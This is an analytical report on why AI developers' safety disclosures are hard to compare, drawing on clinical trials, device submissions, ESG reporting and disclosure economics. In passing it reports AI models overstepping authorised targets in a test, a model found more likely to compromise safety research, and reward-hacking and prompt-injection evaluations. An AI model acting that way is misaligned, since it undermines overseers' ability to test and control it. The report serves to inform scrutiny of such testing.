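# Why AI safety disclosures differ, and what has made disclosures comparable in medicine and sustainability reporting

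## What do these safety disclosures contain, and when are two of them comparable?

An AI safety disclosure is a document in which a developer describes what its AI model can do, what harm the model could cause, how the developer tested it and what safeguards are in place. The leading AI companies publish one with most of their major releases. Each company has largely decided for itself which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish, so a reader comparing two disclosures often cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the methods.

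People in other fields faced this problem long before AI developers did. Drug companies, medical device makers and large corporations all report on matters that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and regulators, investors and researchers have spent decades trying to make those reports comparable. Three of these efforts have left a long enough record to learn from: clinical trial registries, device makers' submissions to the US regulator, and corporate reports on environmental and social performance.

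### Four kinds of disclosure

The AI system card grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors suggested that a short structured document should accompany a trained model. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, the proposed card covered basic facts about the model, its intended uses and predictable misuses, its training and test data, ethical caveats, and performance broken down by factors such as the group of people affected. Researchers at Meta extended the idea in 2022 from single models to whole systems, since a product often combines several models with ordinary software. OpenAI later told NTIA that such documents should also cover use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, because a system's effects depend on these as well.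 Today the developer's own staff write the card, usually for publication with the model. Business customers read it to decide whether to adopt the model, and researchers, journalists and regulators read it to judge whether the developer had good grounds for releasing it. The cards have grown long. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

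A trial registry entry describes one clinical trial in a public database. The best-known database is ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine. Around the time the trial starts, the sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) fills in set fields, including the disease, the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement the sponsor will use to judge whether the treatment worked. After the trial ends, the sponsor adds the results in tables with a fixed format. Patients and their doctors use the registry to find trials to join. Researchers who pool many trials to assess a treatment use it to compare what a sponsor planned to measure with what the sponsor later published.

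The main US route to market for medical devices is the 510(k) process, in which the maker has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the full submission, including engineering and test data, and decide whether the maker may sell the device. The public typically gets a much shorter summary, which the maker writes and the FDA posts after clearance. It leaves out much of what the reviewers saw. Doctors and hospitals can consult the summary when they choose equipment, and rival manufacturers read it because they can use a cleared device as the comparison in their own submissions.

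An ESG report covers a company's environmental, social and governance performance, normally over one year, including greenhouse gas emissions, workplace injuries, pay and the make-up of the board. The company's own staff write it, often using guidelines from a private standard-setter such as the Global Reporting Initiative. Investors and lenders use it to decide where to put their money, rating firms turn it into scores, and customers and campaigners use it to decide which companies to favour or to press for change. Of the three older forms, it is perhaps the most similar to the system card, because both cover many subjects that share no common unit.

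### Complete, comparable, accurate

A disclosure can be incomplete, impossible to compare with others, or inaccurate, and critics tend to conflate these faults. A disclosure's completeness is the share of the items readers need that it contains. Across an industry, completeness is also the share of those who should report who do so. Two disclosures are comparable when differences between their figures reflect differences in what they describe rather than in how it was measured or reported. A disclosure is accurate when its figures match the facts.

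A disclosure can be complete without being accurate or comparable with others. Suppose a hospital is choosing a chatbot and needs four figures for each candidate: how often it answers dangerous requests, refuses harmless ones, gets medical facts wrong and leaks private data. Company A reports all four, but its staff wrote their own test questions, so the hospital cannot compare the figures with other companies'. A fault in the company's counting script also dropped half of the failures, so the reported rates are too low.

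Companies B and C report only the figure for dangerous requests. Both used the same 1,000 requests, the same settings and the same automatic grader, which misses half of the dangerous answers. B therefore reports 2% and C reports 4%, when the true rates are 4% and 8%. The hospital can still correctly conclude that C's chatbot answers dangerous requests twice as often as B's, even though both figures are wrong and three of the four items are missing. Company D also reports a single figure, 3%, which is right because its staff checked every answer by hand. But D wrote its own requests, and if they were milder than the ones B and C used, its chatbot could be more dangerous than either of theirs.

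B and C share the same error, so it doesn't change their ranking. If C alone had switched to a perfect grader, it would have reported 8% and looked four times as dangerous as B. One company's gain in accuracy can therefore make a comparison worse, so better testing by each developer may not make their results comparable.

Some gaps are also easier to interpret than others. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page from the foundation behind a series of reasoning tests, has a blank cell for the model's highest reasoning setting, which the foundation explains by saying that the testing window was too short to fill it. Without an explanation, a gap could mean that the developer never ran the test or that it disliked the result. NTIA made this complaint about model cards, whose differences in form make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

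### What has to match

Comparability is probably the hardest of these properties to check from outside, because it depends on details of method that authors often leave out. For two disclosures to be comparable, at least six things have to match.

Two disclosures are comparable only if they address the same question and use the same measure. A developer could report under the heading of cybersecurity either whether a model can plan a break-in to a computer network or whether it will do so for a stranger who asks, but these are different questions. Even when the question is the same, the measures may differ. Two trials may both test whether a cancer drug helps, while one counts deaths and the other records tumour size.

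Disclosures also describe the test setup: the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts it had, the safeguards in force and the exact model version. The version matters in the same way as the patient population in a trial, where a result from young adults may not hold for older people. Product names are a poor guide to the version. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow the company to offer it to everyone. A reader can therefore infer little from a test of Mythos about how Fable would respond to a would-be hacker.

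The dates must also match. An airline's emissions for 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of its fleet, can't be fairly compared with a rival's emissions for 2023. Finally, both disclosures must use the same rule for choosing which results to report. A developer that runs a test ten times and reports the best result will look better than one that reports the average, and readers can't tell unless the developer says so. Such disclosure is uncommon in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

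### A worked example: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning ability, not safety, but its results show a problem that safety tests share. ARC Prize, which owns the test, has run the same models under two setups and published both scores.

The test consists of small puzzle games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal moves at each step. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. The score depends on whether the model finishes the levels and how few moves it uses, so a score of 70% does not mean that it solved 70% of the puzzles. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game in no more moves than a human baseline, which ARC Prize set at the median for people who completed the level.

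To play, a model needs a harness, the software around it that determines which tools it can reach and what it remembers between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of losing them.

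| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% (probable) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results that the foundation released in December. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a figure of 79% for Fable 5.2 in November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but Fable is ahead with either figure. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not name the harness. The list gives adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so Fable's figure is most likely an adapter score too.

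Fable leads Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness, but Astra is slightly ahead with adapters. A reader who carelessly compared Astra's adapter score with Fable's standard score would find Astra almost 19 points ahead, even though both scores are genuine. The harness also affects the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models' scores, which is no more than 2.5 points with adapters and more than 31 points without them.

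OpenAI and ARC Prize have openly disagreed since the summer about which setup is fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official harness at the time, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six once it could retain its reasoning. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with the technical setup around it, and ARC Prize replied that only a standardised approach, without any provider's special settings, allows fair comparison.

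Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The adapter score is more useful to a customer who will use the model through OpenAI's own interface, and the standard score is more useful to someone who wants to know how models from different companies cope with the same limited help. ARC Prize took much the same view in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and committed to reporting both scores with clear labels. Problems arise when a score appears without its label. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% and did not mention that the standard harness had produced 62.7%.

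To compare two scores, a reader needs to know the reasoning effort, puzzle set, reporting rule and date as well as the harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort that ARC Prize selected. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on ARC Prize's public games and 7.78% on the semi-private set used for verified results. Zeng and colleagues reached 98.98% on the public games with their own harness. They ran one Claude model on every game, used a second Claude model to rerun the games where the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. They disclose this rule, so readers can allow for it rather than take the result for a single model's score on a single pass. The date matters because the best verified score was 7.78% in early July 2026, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July.

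Safety figures have the same problem. OpenAI's launch announcement also described a new test, which gives a model a task that is very hard or can't be done and checks whether it oversteps the limits set for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI stated the condition about safeguards only for the older model. If both models ran without safeguards, the drop is evidence that the newer model itself behaves better. If Astra ran with them, they could account for some or all of the improvement. For ARC-AGI-3, a reader can look up the other score because an outside body owns the test and runs it both ways. OpenAI built the safety test itself, so anyone who wanted a second figure under a different setup would first have to get the test from OpenAI.

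### Five ways of bringing disclosures into line

Legislators, regulators, standard-setters and private critics have relied on five main mechanisms to make disclosures more comparable or more complete.

- A template is a recommended outline of headings and measures, which authors may follow or ignore.
- A mandatory field is a defined item that the author must fill in, in a set format, before a registry or regulator accepts the disclosure.
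- Enforcement means that an authority checks whether organisations have met a reporting duty and penalises those that have not.
- An audit, or assurance, is an independent check of a disclosure that ends in a stated opinion.
- A scorecard is a rating or ranking of organisations that an outsider publishes, and the term includes trackers that name those who have not reported.

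## How far do AI developers' safety reports differ, and how do they change over time?

AI developers have had a suggested outline for their reports since 2019, but they have not kept to common headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. A program that looks for a fact under one heading will miss it in many cards, so anyone who wants that fact from every card has to read them.

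Mamirov and colleagues also sorted the content into 11 categories and judged whether each card covered a category in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards at least mentioned the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% at least mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% bias and fairness. Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-critical categories often fall below half, but the only figure under half in their text is for interpretability (how far people can explain a model's outputs), at roughly 20%. The more serious finding is probably that many cards mentioned safety evaluation, bias or limitations but few described them in detail.

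The Hugging Face sample includes models of every size, so it is a weak guide to the largest developers. For these, the paper examines the documents released with five frontier models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety testing, including attacks by outside red teams, who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on the model's conduct, with sections on reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it) and the model's own welfare. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Google's for Gemini 3 and Meta's for Llama 4 discussed environmental impact.

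Mamirov and colleagues then scored 50 models against a weighted list of items drawn from EU documentation rules and an academic scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their software searched the web for each item and used votes from three language models to rate the information as detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. Developers lost the most points on deceptive behaviour: 148 of a possible 200 (four per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the available points on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% on child safety.

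Language models did all of this scoring, so a majority vote cannot correct an error that all three models share, such as missing a document because the search never found it. The score also measures only completeness, so two developers can both score highly even if their tests are not comparable.

### Two reviews of the 2026 cards

The software gave xAI about 80%, level with Anthropic and Microsoft. People who read the cards have been more critical. Campsie and colleagues, who compared their 22 cards for the newsletter Free Systems in September 2026, wrote that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any extensive documentation. This slightly overstates the case, because xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had come out in April, four months before Grok 4.6, and covered malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The assessments may differ because they measured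 different things. Software that checks whether a topic is covered can give a brief document a high score, while a person comparing that document with one of Anthropic's will notice that it contains much less evidence.

Campsie and colleagues found that the cards serve different purposes. Some focus on capability benchmarks, and others give more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model. Some contain dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful. Many of the tests are specific to the company that reports them. The researchers don't regard this as a fault in itself, since developers often create a test when older ones no longer measure the ability or risk that concerns them. But it means that two launches can each include long tables of results and share very few tests. When a company replaces an outdated benchmark, readers may also be unable to compare its new model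 even with its previous one.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses each report to the size of a trading card. It has 28 cards, including nine for OpenAI's models, seven for Anthropic's and one for xAI's. The format is easy to read, but it leaves little room for the test setup. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, repeats the ARC-AGI-3 score from OpenAI's launch announcement without naming the harness beside it.

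Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute's Centre for AI Security and Safety, examines one card more closely and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its main criticism is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on the company's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. When Simula published the analysis, outsiders could not rerun even the simpler tests, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

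The reviewers' second complaint was that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported regressions but gave them little prominence, under what the reviewers considered a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The new model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injections (malicious text that changes a model's instructions) and at handling self-harm. The reviewers saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A completeness score would not reflect this fault, because the figures are in the card, and a reader who stops at the summary would miss it too.

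Anthropic gave more information than its competitors on how its model compared with others and on contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data and inflate the scores. But Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated data, a change that readers would notice only if they had the older cards to compare.

### One risk compared: biological misuse

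Biological misuse should be one of the easier subjects to compare, because several developers have tested for it over successive models and describe the danger in similar terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers. It found that Anthropic described more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus over 16 pages of its system card, with human and AI baselines, while Google gave moderate detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek reported nothing on R1.

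Anthropic and OpenAI now use thresholds with similar meanings. The Anthropic entries below are for Mythos 5.1, which the company followed with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date of card | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons | High: meaningful help for such people to create known threats |
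| Higher threshold | CB-2: the ability to replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
| Conclusion | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | High reached, Critical not reached |
| Examples of tests | Design of RNA sequences, introduced in May 2026 | Predicting the results of unpublished experiments; inventing methods in computational biology; simulated laboratory work |

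Anthropic's and OpenAI's conclusions look almost identical. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but, with some uncertainty, not the higher one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A reader cannot tell which model is closer to the higher threshold, because the two companies based their judgements on different evidence.

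*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of OpenAI's tests. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics that were not yet public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, used three harmless organisms as stand-ins to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

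OpenAI has good reason to keep the Bio-Probe experiments private, since a model that had seen the results in training would appear to predict them. But keeping them private also makes the test's result harder to compare, because Anthropic cannot run Claude on experiments it doesn't have.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for the High threshold from those for the Critical threshold and puts further assessments under their own heading. Readers can at least see which evidence OpenAI considers relevant to which decision.

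Outsiders have questioned whether Anthropic's tests for the higher threshold are sufficient. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that, to the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was the RNA task from May. The reviewers encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

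The test setup matters here as much as it did for ARC-AGI-3. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside team, tested several variants of the model that differed only in their safeguards. One benchmark consists of requests for help evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders. An early variant with the external filters turned off rarely refused these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

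SecureBio received access on 26 October, got the updated variants on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Depending on the variant tested in those three weeks, a tester could have accurately reported that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused such requests or that it always did.

Google and xAI organise their evidence differently. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the company publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. The details for Gemini 3 Pro are therefore in the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, not in the model's card. xAI uses a single card for Grok 4.20, with one section on the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability and another on how it responds to malicious users.

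Even one company's system cards can be hard to compare. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, the dangerous capabilities section begins on page 71. The GPT-6.2 card, published eleven weeks later, devotes pages 7 to 22 to biology alone. Thresholds can also change between reports. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. "Not reached" in two successive Anthropic cards may therefore refer to different thresholds.

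### Late, missing and edited cards

These comparisons are possible only when a developer has published a card, and in 2025 several developers released models before doing so. OpenAI opened its deep research agent to some paying users on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a card. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google posted a short one about three weeks after the release. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and its card is dated 20 August.

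OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without publishing a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Like Google's "experimental", this is a category that the company applied to its own product. The exemption makes some sense, because writing a full card for every minor update would be a poor use of safety staff. But when the developer decides which releases require a report, an outsider cannot calculate what share of the required reports has appeared. When a card arrived weeks after a release, customers were already using the model, so the card could not help anyone decide whether to adopt it at launch.

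OpenAI published both of its autumn 2026 cards on the day of release, but a card may still change after it is published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and the company added an itemised changelog two days later. Some corrections were small, such as American spellings, but others affected how a reader would interpret a result. Anthropic had labelled figures in three sections with the wrong model's name, and had named the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best score on a test called Vending-Bench.

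The same changelog refers to a change in the model's safeguards. Anthropic originally wrote in the card that it would sometimes alter requests or steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping develop rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company reversed course within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction, and that users now always see when a safeguard has moved them to a weaker model. Simula's reviewers criticised what appears to be the same measure as a covert safeguard. Disclosure had a clear effect here, since critics learned of the practice from the card. Because the safeguards changed, two people who cite the June card could be describing different products.

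OpenAI has edited its cards too. In the change log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) recorded on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. This is good practice because it keeps both the old and new figures available. Readers can compare a later model's score on the updated tests with the figure in the appendix, but not with the one in the main text, which comes from a different test.

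### How much of a safety framework changes without notice?

A system card describes one release. The developer's broader promises are in its safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much developers change these policies without telling readers what changed.

Twelve developers published a framework after the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhu collected 43 versions of these frameworks, nine companion documents and every changelog or announcement in which a developer explained a revision. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that bind the developer to a practice with any force from "must" to "may".

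For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu grouped new commitments separately. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result.

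Zhu then asked what a person would learn from the developer's account of the revision alone. A change was announced if that person would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account identified the commitment, or the general class it belongs to, without the direction or substance of the change. If the account did not identify the change even at that level, it was silent. This gives two versions of the silent revision rate:

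Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64% (252 of 392) under the strict measure, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% (118 of 392) under the lenient measure, which excludes them.

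| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
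| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. These pairs have no rate, so the average excludes them. If the 88 material changes in xAI's revisions were counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Some of the changes were significant. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research from its 2020–2024 rates. It later dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while describing the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this change in any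 of the twelve items in its changelog. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and the company did not identify the removal in its long explanation of the revision.

Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. When the 173 new commitments are included, fewer than half of all material changes did any of these. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

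Developers were also less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more likely to be silent in seven of the eight pairs, all except Anthropic's first revision. But several of those pairs contain only two or four strengthenings, so the pooled result deserves more weight than the count of pairs.

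Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is that people writing a changelog record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. That would produce gaps, but there is no obvious reason why the gaps should favour the company. The other explanation, which fits the data better, is that organisations describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. Zhu does not infer an intent to conceal, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

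#### Does a better changelog help?

Itemised changelogs did only somewhat better than narrative accounts, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, and with only eight pairs the gap could easily be chance. Longer accounts were not much better than shorter ones. The rate fell more clearly as developers listed more separate items. Zhu illustrates this with Microsoft, which listed six items for 21 material changes, and OpenAI, which listed twelve for 42. The example is weaker than it looks, because both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes, yet Microsoft's strict rate was 86% and OpenAI's was 57%. The content of the items must have mattered as well as their number.

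A redline, which marks every alteration to the text, is the only form that leaves nothing out. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, and no other developer in the study has published any. Zhu treated redlined revisions as omitting no changes by definition, then checked this on the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The redline marked all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries together omitted two of them on the strict measure. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, where one would have been most useful.

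A developer can also change a document without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label or at the same address, two of them with material changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a detailed changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

#### How reliable is the coding?

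Like the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Zhu's study relied heavily on a language model. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually, spot-checked the rest, and later re-examined every case where repeat runs had produced different codes. No one else coded the material independently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is also one of the companies studied, although its rates are not unusually low.

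The models agreed well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but less on whether the developer had announced it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on this last question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. The two models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. Zhu's own corrections mostly moved changes from silent to partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate, so they are not evidence that Zhu was looking for the most dramatic result.

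The unit of counting matters more. If a developer announces a change to a whole section and Zhu has divided that section into ten commitments, the changes to several of them can count as silent. Counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No equivalent figure exists for privacy policies, building codes or any other regulated standard, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. The finding that developers leave many changes unidentified looks solid, but the exact percentage looks much less reliable.

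#### The case for a duty to list changes

Zhu argues that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. California and the EU already require developers to explain or justify revisions, but a company can give reasons for a new policy without identifying each promise it has altered. An auditor who compares the company's conducts with its current framework would then accept every commitment weakened without notice as the normal standard. The strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

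Such a duty would add little work, because a developer has both versions of the text and can generate a redline automatically. Zhu accepts that a redline would satisfy the duty, but it would only partly solve the problem. A redline marks a corrected comma and a deleted safety commitment in the same way, so a company could comply fully and still leave readers to find the important edits among hundreds of trivial ones. In the revision that Zhu checked, the redline also left the direction of two of the five material changes unclear. A short list of material changes would be easier to use, but the developer would decide what belongs on it, so readers would also need the redline to check that the list was complete.

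## Why does voluntary disclosure not settle on a common form?

Economists have argued that companies would disclose everything voluntarily if customers treated silence as bad news, because every company except the worst would do better by publishing its results. They call this process unravelling. AI developers don't disclose everything, and the assumptions behind the argument help explain why.

### How silence unravels

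Suppose 100 developers each know how good their model's safeguards are on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer.

If nobody publishes, customers assume every model has the average score of 50. Developers with higher scores, such as 80, therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, customers infer that a silent developer scores below 50 and value its model at 25, the average of the rest. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too, and the value customers place on a silent developer's model falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards zero. Eventually, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

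Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result and credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but may not lie, and a buyer decides how much to purchase. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he hides something only if the buyer's estimate of the product's quality is at least as high as the truth. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves is right on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding facts.

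The argument holds only if disclosure is free, published results are true and checkable, and everyone knows that the developer has the information. Readers must also be sceptical about gaps and agree on a single scale. None of these conditions is fully met for AI safety reports.

### When publishing has a cost

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching notes from Stanford University, gives the condition for the score at which a company starts to publish. Call this cut-off T and the cost c, measured on the same scale as quality. A developer exactly at the cut-off gets T − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, customers value it at the average of everyone below T, which is T/2. At the cut-off the two must be equal:

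T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

With a cost of 10, every developer scoring below 20 stays silent. A developer at 20 ends up with 10 either way, because publishing leaves it with 20 minus the cost, and silence gives it the silent group's average of 10. The silent share is twice the cost because the silent group's average is half the cut-off score, so a developer at the cut-off gains only half its score by publishing. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes, since even a developer with a perfect score would keep at most 50, which it gets anyway when everyone is silent.

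Disclosure takes staff time and computing power, but what rivals learn from it may matter more. Smith's notes distinguish good news that discourages competitors, such as a technical advantage they cannot copy, from good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they could also make. A company has strong reason to publish the first kind and some reason to hide the second. If competitors can copy a working safeguard, a description of it is closer to the second kind.

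According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia later showed that the disclosure cut-off falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. If that holds for AI, more precise tests would lead companies to disclose more, even if publishing the results cost as much as it does today.

Cost alone probably can't explain why the largest developers' reports differ. These companies already write very long system cards, and adding one widely used test would often cost little by comparison. Fixed costs better explain why some smaller developers publish almost nothing.

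### When nobody knows whether the test was run

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the company has the information. Suppose a share q of developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. A developer with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

The silent group has two parts. The developers without a result make up a share q of the total and have an average quality of 50. The developers with a result below the cut-off T make up a share (1 − q) × T/100 and have an average quality of T/2. Customers value silence at the average of the whole group, and a developer at the cut-off is indifferent between that value and its own score:

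T = [50q + (1 − q)(T/100)(T/2)] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(T/100)]

Multiplying both sides by the bottom line and collecting the terms gives:

qT + (1 − q)T²/200 = 50q

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is:

T = 100(√q − q)/(1 − q) = 100√q/(1 + √q)

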